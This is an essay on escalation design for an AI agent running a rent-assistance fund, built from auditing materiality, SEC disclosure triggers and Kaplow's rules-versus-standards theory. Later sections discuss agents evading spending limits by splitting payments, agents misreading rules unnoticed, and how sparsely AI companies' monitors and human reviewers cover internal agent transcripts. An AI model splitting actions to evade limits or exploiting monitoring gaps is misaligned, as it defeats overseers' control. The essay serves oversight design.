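The standard doesn't specify how many estimates have to lean the same way before the auditor should suspect bias. Three is weak evidence, because if each estimate were equally likely to err in either direction, all three would lean the same way a quarter of the time by chance, compared with once in 512 for ten. But she has to look at the total whatever she thinks of the managers' motives, because the same estimates distort profit just as much if the managers are honest optimists.

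### Errors carried from one year to the next

Small errors can also add up over time. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) uses the example of a company that records $20 too much expense every year for a bill it expects to pay later. After five years, the liability in its accounts is $100 too high.

Companies had two ways of measuring such an error. The current-year method, which accountants call "rollover", counts only the $20 that arose this year. The cumulative method, or "iron curtain", counts the whole $100 in the liability. If the threshold is $50, the error exceeds it in the third year under the cumulative method, when the total reaches $60. It never exceeds the threshold under the current-year method, because each year adds only $20.

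Some companies that used the current-year method let an error grow until correcting it would have distorted a year's profit. A few then told the SEC's staff that the error should stay in the accounts forever.

The cumulative method, by contrast, can miss an error in the current year's profit. Suppose the company corrects the whole $100 in the fifth year. The liability is now right, so the method shows no error. But only $20 of the correction belongs to that year. The other $80 belongs to the previous four, so the fifth year's profit is $80 too high. That overstatement is material if the threshold is $50, so the company has to correct the earlier years' figures, although none of them was wrong by more than $20. It can do this the next time it files those figures, without amending its old reports.

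In the bulletin's other example, a company records $110 of this year's revenue in the previous year, and $50 of next year's revenue in this one. This year's revenue is $60 too low, but the amount customers owe at year-end is $50 too high. With a threshold of $55, only the current-year method would catch the error.

The SEC's staff therefore issued a bulletin telling companies to use both methods and to adjust the accounts if either shows a material error. One method checks the year's profit, and the other checks the company's assets and debts at the end of the year. Investors rely on both sets of figures. The bulletin gives the staff's views, and other countries are less strict. The FRC accepts different approaches to errors from earlier years and says that using the same one each time makes the results consistent.

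### Four readings of the rent fund's rules

Suppose the fund reduces a grant by 30 cents for every dollar of the household's monthly income. The rules don't define "income", and some employers repay their workers' travel costs through the payslip. The agent counts these repayments as income, which reduces the grant by $60 for a cleaner who gets back $200 a month in bus fares.

A caseworker who noticed this might think it slightly harsh, but she could hardly call it a mistake, and $60 is below even the $100 level for households facing eviction. If 10,000 grants include such repayments, the reading moves $600,000 a year, well above the fund's overall materiality of $400,000. The agent has also made three smaller choices:

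| The agent's reading | Grants affected | Effect on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel repayments count as income | 10,000 | −$60 | −$600,000 |
| Overtime in one busy month counts as regular pay | 3,000 | −$50 | −$150,000 |
| A rent increase counts only once there is a new lease | 2,000 | −$75 | −$150,000 |
| Grocery money from a grown-up child counts as income | 5,000 | −$30 | −$150,000 |

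Each of the last three readings is below the working level of $300,000, so a designer who tested them one at a time would let them all through. Together they take $450,000 from tenants, which is above the overall level. Like the manufacturer's estimates, each is defensible and all lean in the same direction.

The agent should therefore escalate the rule it is applying as well as the individual case. If it referred every affected grant, the caseworkers would receive up to 20,000 files and need more than seven years to get through them, but the residents' committee could settle all four readings in one meeting. Auditors save time in a similar way when they find many small uncorrected errors, because the FRC lets them report the number of errors and their total amount instead of describing each one.

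The agent should also estimate the effect over a full year when it first adopts the reading. If it waited until the travel repayments had moved $400,000, it would refer the question after about 6,700 grants, or eight months. If the committee hears about it after one month, the reading will have affected about 830 grants and $50,000, and the fund can still pay those tenants the difference.

To make this possible, the agent has to log more than its decisions. For each reading, the log needs:

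- the words in the fund's rules that the agent had to interpret, the reading it chose and the most plausible alternative;
- every application in which it used that reading;
- how much each grant would have changed under the alternative, and in which direction;
- the date the agent first used the reading, and the date, if any, when the committee approved it.

Unlike an auditor, who may have to project from a sample, the designer can use a program to recalculate all 10,000 grants under the alternative reading. The result shows how much money depends on the choice of reading, and that amount is an error only if the committee rejects the agent's reading.

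But the agent can log a reading only if it notices that it has made one. To catch readings the agent doesn't notice, the fund depends on people finding something odd in a file, and then it does need to project from what they find. Suppose caseworkers check 200 grants chosen at random and find three that are $60 too low because the agent overlooked the second page of a lease. Across 40,000 grants, that suggests 600 such errors totaling $36,000, which is above the fund's trivial amount of $20,000 and belongs on the list. Because the estimate rests on only three errors, the true figure could easily be twice as high. The projection also works only for a random sample. If the caseworkers found the same three errors among cases that the agent had referred as doubtful, they would probably overestimate the total.

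The fund should add up the readings that the committee hasn't yet approved and carry the total over from year to year. A reading that moves $150,000 a year would then pass $400,000 in its third year, even if it were the only one. Once the committee approves a reading, the fund should remove it from the total, as a company does with an error it has corrected. The total also helps the fund decide when to search harder for other unapproved readings. After the first two $150,000 readings bring it to $300,000, somebody should search for others before a third turns up.

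A designer could defeat this by dividing readings too finely. If bus fares, train fares and petrol were three separate readings, each would affect less money than a single reading covering all travel repayments. Adding up everything that depends on the same word in the rules prevents this.

Netting opposite effects is even less acceptable at the fund than in a company's accounts. Suppose one reading gives 2,000 households $200 too little and another gives 2,000 different households $200 too much. The fund's total spending is right, but the overpayments don't help the households that were underpaid. So the fund needs one total that ignores the direction of the effects, to show how much money has gone to the wrong people, and another that keeps the direction, to show whether the agent tends to underpay.

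### Harms that don't add up

Auditors can add errors together because most of the errors are sums of money. The fund's agent can also make mistakes that have no dollar amount, such as sending a letter to the wrong address, answering an applicant late or closing her file by mistake. Nobody can add three misdirected letters to $90,000 of underpayments and compare the total with $400,000.

Auditors face a smaller version of this problem with misstatements in written disclosures, such as a misleading description of a company's risks. The FRC says that auditors can't add these misstatements together but must still judge them collectively, for instance by checking whether several concern the same matter or whether one kind keeps recurring. This is sensible, but it gives auditors no way to tell when there are too many.

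The designer could put a price on every harm, as the city did when it valued a wrongful eviction at $10,000. This works acceptably for harms that people often compare with money. But any price would be arbitrary for a letter that tells a violent man where his former partner is applying for housing, and a low price could hide that harm in the total. It seems better to count each kind of harm separately, with its own threshold, and show the committee all the counts together.

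Even when every loss is in money, the total doesn't fully measure the harm if the losses fall on different people. If 10,000 households lose $60 each, the total is $600,000, the same as if 600 households lose $1,000 each. The second case is probably much worse, because a household that loses its whole grant may lose its home. The log should therefore show how the losses are spread as well as their total.

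### Copies that make the same mistake

If twenty clerks decided the fund's applications, some would count travel repayments as income and others wouldn't. Suppose each handled 500 of the 10,000 cases and was equally likely to pay $60 too little or $60 too much. Their errors would partly cancel, and the net effect on the budget would typically be about $134,000 instead of $600,000. More importantly, their disagreement would sooner or later lead one of them to ask the manager what "income" meant. Twenty copies of one AI model would probably all read the word the same way, so no disagreement would prompt the question.

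Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how little extra copies add. They had ten copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean that one copy's errors told you nothing about another's and 1 that they were identical. For N forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

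N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With N = 10 and ρ = 0.70, the formula gives about 1.4. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the result cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. A test with forty copies confirmed this. The questions concerned popular misconceptions, which may have made the copies look more alike than they would in other work. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so today's leading models could behave differently.

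A second model from another company is a better but still partial check. In the same experiments, the correlation between different models was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, so the problem may persist as models improve.

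Models' errors can also fall in the same direction, like those in the manufacturer's estimates. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all now outdated, to forecast 568 events. All three overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, but that figure is hard to interpret, since the errors of two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have a correlation of 1.

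Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. That caveat also applies to the 60%, because some wrong answers are tempting to everybody, and even independent people would agree on them more than a third of the time.

None of these researchers tested how models read the rules of a benefits programme, so the fund can't use their figures. It can still avoid assuming that the agent's errors are independent. If three copies of the agent agree that travel repayments are income, the designer should count that as one opinion. If a caseworker finds a misreading in one file, the fund should assume that every similar file contains it until someone has recalculated that file.

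## Writing triggers that apply whatever the size

Some matters need a person's attention even if they happen once and involve little money. US disclosure law handles many of them with fixed triggers, which are events, sums or percentages that require a report whether or not a reasonable investor would care.

### Events and sums that someone must report

A public company files Form 8-K to report certain events between its regular reports, usually within four business days of the event. It must report a bankruptcy even if investors have expected it for months.

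A company must also file the form when its auditor resigns or is dismissed. Most changes are harmless, such as a move to a cheaper firm. But an auditor sometimes leaves because she won't approve the accounts, and the company would then be tempted to call the change routine. So the company must disclose any disagreements with the auditor from the last two years, and ask her to state in a letter whether its explanation is correct.

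If a board decides that investors should no longer rely on published financial statements because of an error, it must also announce that decision. This trigger still depends partly on judgment, since the board must first decide that the error was material.

Other triggers are dollar amounts. A company must disclose a deal worth more than $120,000 with a director, an executive, a large shareholder or their close family, if that person has a material interest in it. Suppose the manufacturer gives its chief executive's brother a $150,000 consulting contract. The contract is under 4% of the auditor's $4 million threshold, but the company must still disclose it, because the chief executive should not be the one to decide whether shareholders would care.

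If a government brings a pollution case against a company, the company must report it unless it reasonably expects a penalty below $300,000. In the 1970s companies had to report every such case, and their filings filled up with minor infractions. A percentage threshold would have excluded nearly every case against an oil company, because few fines are large compared with its assets. Since 2020 a company has been able to set its own threshold, up to $1 million or 1% of its current assets, whichever is lower, if it discloses that threshold.

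An investor who buys more than 5% of a company's voting shares and wants to influence how it is run must file a Schedule 13D within five business days, because other shareholders want to know if a takeover may be coming. If investors only had to report "important" purchases, they would have an incentive to judge their own unimportant. Passive investors can file the shorter Schedule 13G instead.

### Lines that the SEC may move

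The SEC is reviewing Regulation S-K, the rulebook that contains the $120,000 and $300,000 thresholds. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, SEC chairman Atkins complained that the rulebook makes companies publish much immaterial information along with what investors need. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) listed a broad proposal for October 2026, but in late November A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) still described a line-by-line review in progress. A narrower proposal from May also covers deals with insiders, and Mondaq lists companies' policies for approving such deals among the affected disclosures.

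Companies must currently report an executive's perquisites, such as personal flights on the company jet, once they total $10,000 a year. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) reports that the SEC proposed on 13 November to raise this threshold to $150,000. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026), so the $10,000 threshold still applies.

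The proposal would also give companies more freedom in valuing perquisites. Suppose the manufacturer spends $170,000 on fuel and fees for its chief executive's private flights, but the tax rules value those flights at $60,000. Only the first figure is above the new line, and a bright line doesn't achieve much if the people it applies to can choose which figure to use.

A trigger can also change when someone edits a definition elsewhere. Companies must file a Form 8-K about certain departures and pay arrangements of their "named executive officers". The November proposal would usually cut that group from five people to two. Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) reports that the SEC therefore expects about 695 fewer of these filings each year. Similarly, if an AI agent must ask before it alters a "sensitive" file, anyone who shortens the list of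 sensitive files also weakens the trigger, perhaps by accident.

### Kaplow's test

Kaplow's theory of rules and standards helps to explain why the law uses lines for some matters and judgment for others. Because lawmakers settle a rule's content in advance, it costs more to write than a standard. But a standard costs more to apply, because people and courts have to work out what it requires each time. His argument is mostly verbal, but a simple version says that a rule is cheaper if

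W_R − W_S < n × (A_S − A_R)

where W_R and W_S are the costs of writing the rule and the standard, A_R and A_S are the costs of applying each of them to one case, and n is the number of cases.

Suppose the rent fund needs to decide what counts as proof of rent. A list of acceptable documents costs $5,000 to write and $1 to use on each application. A standard of "adequate proof" costs $500 to write and $6 to use on each application. The list costs $4,500 more to write but saves $5 each time, so it pays for itself after 900 applications, which the fund receives in less than a week. If the question came up only 20 times a year, breaking even would take 45 years.

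Varied cases also favour a standard, since whoever writes a rule has to anticipate many situations, most of which may never occur.

Errors can matter more than either cost. If the list turns away one applicant in a hundred even though they have good proof of some other kind, and each loses $1,000, the average loss is $10 per application, twice what the list saves. Kaplow would reply that this is a fault of simple rules, not of rules in general. The city could add documents to the list, which would make it more accurate but more expensive to write.

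His test explains most of the triggers in securities law. Many investors cross 5%, and they all cross it in the same way, so the work of writing a rule is spread over many cases. Few public companies go bankrupt in a year, but the bankruptcy rule took almost no work to write because bankruptcy law had already defined the event. Cyberattacks vary enormously, and the SEC left their importance to judgment.

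The test works less well for deals with insiders. These can be leases, loans or jobs for relatives, and that variety seems to favour a standard. But the simple comparison of costs leaves out who would apply the standard. Here it would often be someone with an interest in calling the deal immaterial, which seems a good reason to prefer a fixed rule, even a crude one.

The SEC's current preference for materiality over lists moves some of the work from the SEC to companies. Terrell said similar changes in 2020 seemed to increase the burden on companies to work out what is material, and A&O Shearman gives a similar warning about the 2026 agenda. Akin reports that the SEC nevertheless expects its pay proposal to save each company an average of $244,000 a year. But surveys in the proposal suggest that covering only two executives could cut preparation time by 30% to 60%, so much of the saving may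 come from requiring less disclosure.

An AI agent can apply a vague standard for a few cents, but checking its decisions is still expensive. A caseworker can see in seconds whether the agent obeyed "hold any payment to a new bank account", but to check whether it obeyed "hold any suspicious payment", she has to judge the payment herself. A designer who uses Kaplow's test should therefore include the cost of checking in the cost of applying the standard.

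### Conduct just below a line

People who know where a line is can stay under it, as the companies that kept deliberate errors below 5% did. Companies have even stayed small to avoid a rule. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the SEC gave companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million extra time to comply with expensive new rules on internal controls. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found that some of these companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reported lower earnings than comparable companies, probably because they would have lost the exemption if they had grown.

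A drafter can make such a line harder to avoid by measuring over a longer period. The SEC's strictest reporting requirements apply to companies with at least $700 million of publicly held shares, measured on one day a year. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* (2026) describes a proposal to raise the line to $2 billion and use the average share price over ten trading days. A company would change category only after two consecutive years on the other side of the line. The longer period should also keep companies from switching back and forth because of one unusual trading day.

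Another defence is to add related conduct together. Suppose ten investors each own 0.9% of a company and agree to act together. The law counts them as a "group" that owns 9%, so they have to report. In October 2026 the SEC published a report on Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition, some of whose members had supported new directors at ExxonMobil in 2021. Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions, “Group” Formation* (2026) explains that, in the SEC's view, an agreement can be implied. For example, a coalition might alert its members to particular votes and pressure those who vote differently, which could be evidence of an agreement.

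The SEC took no enforcement action, but the report shows a drawback of this defence. An investor can look up whether she owns 5%, but she needs judgment to decide whether her conversations with other investors amount to an implied agreement. Protecting a bright line with a judgment standard brings back some of the uncertainty that the line was supposed to remove.

Lawmakers can also forbid people from deliberately staying under a reporting threshold. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and since 1986 it has been a crime to split up deposits to prevent a report. But a shopkeeper may deposit $9,000 at a time for innocent reasons. A Treasury inspector reviewed a sample of cases in which the IRS had seized money under this law and found that most of the owners appeared to have earned it legally.

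When a fixed trigger depends on an earlier judgment, people can avoid the trigger by changing the judgment. A company that finds an old error to be material must announce that its accounts are unreliable. If it finds the error immaterial to the earlier years, it can often correct the figures in its next report without that announcement. Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, said in 2022 that corrections of this second kind had grown from about 35% of restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. Errors may have become less serious, since the total number of restatements was also falling. But executives who might lose bonuses or their reputations have a reason to prefer correcting errors without an announcement.

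### A judgment with a deadline

In July 2023, the SEC adopted a rule on cyberattacks, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, that combines a judgment standard with a fixed deadline. According to *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update*, a company must file within four business days of determining that an incident is material, and describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company.

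Suppose the manufacturer discovers intruders in its network on a Monday and decides the following Monday that the attack is material. It must file by that Friday. If it decides the attack is immaterial, it does not have to file.

Because the deadline runs from the materiality decision, a company could gain time by not deciding. Taft's *SEC Proposes New Current and Periodic Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* shows that the SEC anticipated this in its first draft, which required a decision "as soon as reasonably practicable" after discovering an incident. The final rule says "without unreasonable delay". The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include a board committee postponing its meeting beyond the time it normally needs to convene, and a company rewriting its procedures to give itself more time.

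A company can file before it knows everything, say which facts are missing, and add them later. It can also delay filing if the US Attorney General finds that publication would threaten national security or public safety. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied its customers' call records, and it disclosed the theft in July after the Justice Department approved two delays.

The early filings were odd because they reported attacks that the companies had not found to be material. In January 2024 Microsoft used Item 1.05 to report that Russian state hackers had read its executives' emails, but said that the attack had not materially affected its operations and that it had not yet decided whether its finances would suffer. The next month UnitedHealth reported an attack on its payments business, also without having decided that the effect was likely to be material. Companies probably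 thought filing too late was much riskier than filing too early.

In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who headed the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, asked companies to stop using Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found material. They could report those under Item 8.01, which is for voluntary disclosures. He worried that investors would otherwise misunderstand the filings and pay less attention to the serious ones. If a company later decided the incident was material, it would have four business days to file again under Item 1.05.

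UnitedHealth's filing makes his advice seem less clearly right. The attack ended up costing the company about $3 billion, so investors were right to take the early notice seriously. But following his advice would still have given them the same news, under a more accurate heading.

The law firm Paul Hastings counted 75 filings about cyber incidents by 48 companies in roughly the first year. More than three-quarters appeared within eight days of discovery, which suggests that few of these companies used the materiality judgment to delay filing. Fewer than one in ten described a material effect, which could mean that most of the incidents were minor or that companies didn't yet know the extent of the damage. The count can't include companies that wrongly judged an attack immaterial and didn't file.

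Banking groups have petitioned the SEC to abolish Item 1.05, arguing that early publication can help attackers and interfere with confidential reports to the authorities. A good example of the first problem came in November 2023, when a criminal gang complained to the SEC that one of its own victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack, although the rule was not yet in force. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) include letters from a manufacturers' association and from consumer groups. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026) asks that any changes to the cyber rules also cover foreign companies.

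Item 1.05 is useful to an agent's designer because it sets a fixed deadline for reporting an incident once someone decides it matters, even though that decision may need judgment.

### Rules that developers already use for agents

The escalation rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* leaves less to judgment. At the rent fund, it might require the agent to refer a decision if its confidence was below 90%, if the action was on a list of irreversible ones, such as deleting records and closing accounts, or if a payment exceeded $5,000. The agent might then handle four cases like this:

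| Case | Confidence | On the list? | Payment | Referred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the woman on her cousin's sofa | 97% | No | $0 | No |
| Counting a cleaner's bus fares as income | 98% | No | $940 | No |
| Writing to a home where a violent partner still lives | 99% | No | $0 | No |
| Paying $6,000 to a family whose papers are all in order | 99% | No | $6,000 | Yes |

Under the rule, the agent refers the only case that needs no discussion. The designer could add letters to the list, since nobody can unsend one, but then the agent would have to refer all 50,000 applicants' letters. The underlying problem is that the rule leaves out who will be harmed and who has the right to decide.

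The agent could also get around the spending limit by splitting a $6,000 payment in two, perhaps without intending to avoid review. The limit should therefore apply to the total paid for one household over, say, three months, just as securities law adds up a series of similar deals with the same insider.

Such a rule is still worth having, though it shouldn't be the only one. A spending limit will stop an agent that adds two zeros to a payment, even if the agent is completely confident.

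Developers have published lists of actions that an agent must confirm with its user. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said that the agent would ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, such as purchases, and that users would have to watch it do certain tasks, such as sending email. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse some risky tasks, including bank transfers. Anthropic's browser agent, announced the following month, asks before it publishes content, makes a purchase or shares personal data. Google's December 2025 plans for an agent in Chrome require confirmation before the agent makes a purchase or payment, sends a message, or visits a banking or medical site.

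Kaplow's test supports these lists because agents make purchases and send messages very often, the cases are alike, and software can usually recognise them. But everything on the lists is an action on a screen, and an agent that misreads the word "income" could work for months without taking any of those actions.

The lists also differ in how firmly they are enforced. OpenAI reported in the system card for Operator, an earlier agent, that the model asked for confirmation in about 92% of the test cases where it should have. If only the model's training enforces a rule such as "always ask before buying", the agent will sometimes break it, even though users may think of it as a bright line. A separate program that blocks the payment until someone approves it is more reliable, and a fixed trigger is usually simple enough for such a program to apply.

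### Three triggers for the rent fund

**An applicant reports violence or threats at home.** The application form can include a direct question about this. If she answers yes, the software should hold every letter and telephone call until a caseworker has agreed on a safe way to contact her. The rule requires little more than that question, and the same response is right in nearly every case. A standard such as "hold letters that could endanger someone" would leave the agent to infer danger from files that seldom mention it. Some applicants won't answer the question honestly, so the agent should also refer a file if something else in it suggests danger.

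**A landlord's bank details change.** Before the next payment, a caseworker should call the landlord on a number the fund already had, not one from the message announcing the change, which a thief could have written. These cases are alike, and a program can spot them without judgment. A standard such as "watch for fraud" would be much harder to check. Suppose one change in fifty is fraudulent and the false account would receive five grants of $1,000 before anyone noticed. A $30 call would prevent an expected loss of up to $100.

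If there are 150 reports of violence and 200 changes of bank details a year, these triggers will add about seven reviews a week. The caseworkers had room for 11 reviews a week after the eviction and near-limit cases, so about four would be left for everything else.

**The agent is about to refuse someone for a reason the residents' committee hasn't approved.** The committee can start with a list of reasons, such as a monthly income above $3,000 or an earlier grant in the same year. The agent must choose one for each refusal, and the software should hold any refusal that doesn't fit. It would hold the refusal of the woman on the sofa even if the agent were certain that she didn't qualify, because "has no tenancy" is not on the list.

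Under Kaplow's test, a list is better here because the fund refuses 10,000 applications a year, mostly for a few common reasons. The committee can consider unusual households when they apply instead of trying to imagine them all in advance.

A reason that is too broad would weaken the list. If the list included "not at risk of losing her home", the agent could apply that reason to the woman on the sofa and never refer her. Each reason should therefore be a fact that a second program or a caseworker can check against the documents.

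The list would grow as the committee decided new cases. Kaplow observed that the first decision under a standard can act as a rule for later decisions if people treat it as precedent, so the designer can add the committee's ruling on the sofa to the list.

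## Deciding who is told and how soon

When a trigger holds a payment or a refusal, somebody has to review it. Auditors use several thresholds, each with a different recipient. At the manufacturer, management hears about errors above $200,000, the audit committee hears about those that management leaves uncorrected, and the public hears if they are material.

### Three grades of weakness in a company's controls

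Auditors also report control weaknesses that may not have caused any error yet. A control is a step that prevents or catches errors, such as having a second person approve each large payment. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, auditors of larger public companies examine these controls as well as the accounts, and sort any weaknesses into three grades.

| Grade | How likely an error is | How large it could be | Who must hear |
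|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | No minimum | No minimum | Management |
| Significant deficiency | No fixed level | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for the people who oversee financial reporting | Management and the audit committee |
| Material weakness | A "reasonable possibility" | Material | Management, the audit committee and the public |

A reasonable possibility is anything more than remote, so it can be well below 50%. Suppose one clerk at the manufacturer can both add new suppliers and pay them, and she handles $20 million in payments a year. If a colleague compares every payment with a delivery, the gap in controls is probably only a deficiency. If nobody does, the company may have a material weakness even if the clerk has never stolen anything, because the grade depends on what could go wrong.

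The PCAOB defines the middle grade by who should hear about it. Its first standard, in 2004, instead defined it by a more than remote likelihood of an error that was "more than inconsequential". The PCAOB dropped that wording in 2007, partly because it worried that auditors were spending their time searching for minor problems. An auditor now only has to plan her work to find material weaknesses, but she must report any lesser deficiencies she comes across.

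All these reports must be in writing. The auditor must report material weaknesses to management and the audit committee before she publishes her opinion, which will say that the company's controls are not effective.

AS 1305 covers audits in which the auditor gives an opinion on the accounts but not on the controls, as at many smaller companies. She must still report significant deficiencies and material weaknesses in writing to management and the audit committee before she signs her opinion. She can report them earlier if they are important or need quick correction. Under either standard, if the audit committee is doing its job badly, she must write to the full board.

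### Errors that management has already corrected

Under AS 1301, the auditor must give the audit committee the same list of uncorrected misstatements it gave management. Someone must also explain to the committee why the errors are immaterial, including any qualitative factors. The auditor must warn that the errors could still make a later year's accounts materially wrong.

The committee also hears about some errors that management has corrected, if they were more than clearly trivial and the company might not have found them without the audit. If the auditor finds that inventory is overstated by $1 million and management corrects it, the accounts are right, but whatever let the error through is still there and may let through another next year that the auditor's sample misses.

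The auditor must tell the committee all of this before she issues her report. If a matter is urgent, she can tell the chair first, as long as she tells the other members before the report comes out.

### Illegal acts under Section 10A

Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. It tells an auditor what to do if she comes across a likely illegal act, which can include a deliberate misstatement too small to be material:

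1. She informs the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable, and makes sure that the audit committee knows. She can skip this step only if the act is clearly inconsequential.
2. She reports to the full board if she concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that senior management and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and that she will probably have to depart from her standard opinion or resign as a result.
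3. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and must send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, she has one more business day to send her own report to the SEC. She may also resign, but she must send the report anyway.

Suppose the manufacturer has paid a $50,000 bribe and recorded it as a consulting fee. The sum is only a quarter of the clearly trivial amount, but the auditor must still make sure that management and the audit committee know about it. If they dismiss the manager who paid it and correct the records, Section 10A may require no further reporting. But suppose the bribe won a large contract, the likely fine is $10 million, and the directors do nothing. If the auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by Tuesday. If it doesn't, the auditor must do so by Wednesday.

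The strict deadlines apply only to the last two steps. An auditor who takes three months to conclude that the board has failed to act delays every later step by three months. The four-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks has the same weakness.

### Lawyers who report upward

Lawyers who represent public companies before the SEC have a similar duty under Part 205, a rule that took effect in 2003. A lawyer who sees evidence of a material violation of securities law, or of a similar breach of duty, must report it to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must look into it and tell the lawyer the outcome. If the lawyer doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the board. She can go directly to one of these bodies if she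 reasonably believes that telling the two executives would be futile.

The lawyer's threshold is much higher than the auditor's. The violation must be material, and the evidence must be credible and strong enough that it would be "unreasonable" for a competent lawyer not to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. That double negative gives a lawyer who has doubts considerable room to stay silent.

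The lawyer's duty to report also ends inside the company. In 2002 the SEC proposed requiring outside lawyers whose warnings were ignored to resign and tell the SEC that they had done so for professional reasons. Lawyers objected that clients would stop confiding in them, and the SEC never adopted the proposal. A lawyer may tell the SEC about some serious violations without the client's consent, but doesn't have to. Treating lawyers differently from auditors is defensible, because an auditor works for the benefit of investors and a lawyer gives better advice to a client who speaks freely. But it means a board can ignore its lawyer and the SEC may never hear about it.

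### How often anyone reaches the top

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, counted 29 Section 10A reports to the SEC between January 1996 and May 2003, or about four a year. In a separate study, it found 919 restatements due to accounting irregularities between January 1997 and June 2002. Most of the restatements probably didn't meet all the conditions for a report, so the comparison proves little. Still, 29 reports is few for a period that included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

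The number of auditors' reports could be small because the law works. A board that knows the SEC will be told next has a strong reason to deal with an illegal act. Or auditors may be avoiding conclusions that would oblige them to report a client who pays their fees. We can't tell from the count alone which explanation is right. We know even less about the lawyers' reports, which stay inside companies and are usually confidential. The SEC has seldom brought a case under Part 205.

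The evidence on weak controls is better because companies have to publish material weaknesses. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weakness while the errors were occurring, and the share fell over time. Larger companies and those that needed to raise money were less likely to report one. The result doesn't apply to companies in general, because the sample included only companies whose accounts had turned out to be wrong. But it shows that many weaknesses became public only after they had led to errors in the accounts.

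### Low thresholds at the bottom, and a way past people who don't act

Under the auditor's rules, smaller matters are reported to people lower down, who can often fix a problem quickly. An agent's designer can copy this feature.

The second is that a recipient who fails to act loses control of the matter. This helps even if the auditor never bypasses managers, because they know she can. It also protects against a recipient who is part of the problem, such as a chief executive who approved the bribe.

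Both features depend on somebody being willing to pass the matter on. An AI agent has no fees to lose, but the people who run it might prefer fewer reports. A separate program should therefore send the notices to recipients the designer has listed in advance. This also stops the agent from choosing its own recipients and, for example, writing to the police to accuse a landlord of fraud because it misread a lease.

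### How much flagged activity people read at AI companies

AI developers already escalate suspicious behaviour by their own agents, and software does nearly all of the sorting. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), an Apollo Research report, collects what developers have disclosed about the agents they use internally. At Anthropic, monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, a news report on figures that Anthropic released in September, gives the same two numbers and adds that further automated review selects the highest-priority cases for people to read.

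People read about one flagged transcript in 2,000. The monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts, from which Pistillo and colleagues calculate a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer from the company's own account that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions were escalated for review. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

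Anthropic also has safeguards besides people. According to Mint, another of its monitors checks every action on the company's most-used internal platform before the agent carries it out. In August 2026, it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000.

These ratios don't show whether people read enough transcripts. If 40 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts contain something that a person ought to know, 50 readings could be enough, provided the software picks the right ones. If 1,000 do, people will miss at least 950 even if the software ranks the transcripts perfectly.

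The later automated review determines which flags people read, and in practice the number of readers sets its threshold. If Anthropic made its first monitor twice as sensitive, it would get 200,000 flags a week instead of 100,000, but people would still read about 50. At ten minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take almost 17,000 hours a week, the work of more than 400 full-time staff.

The rent fund's caseworkers also read 50 cases a week, but from fewer than 1,000 decisions, so their position is much easier. The designer should still ask at what point a case reaches a person. If a second program decides which of the agent's referrals the caseworkers see, the committee should approve that program's threshold as well as the agent's.

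### Delays after the alarm

Starting a review quickly doesn't guarantee a quick response. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the agent two and a half hours after that. Because almost all of the delay came after the review began, a deadline for starting it would have helped little, and the designer needs to set a deadline for acting on the flag.

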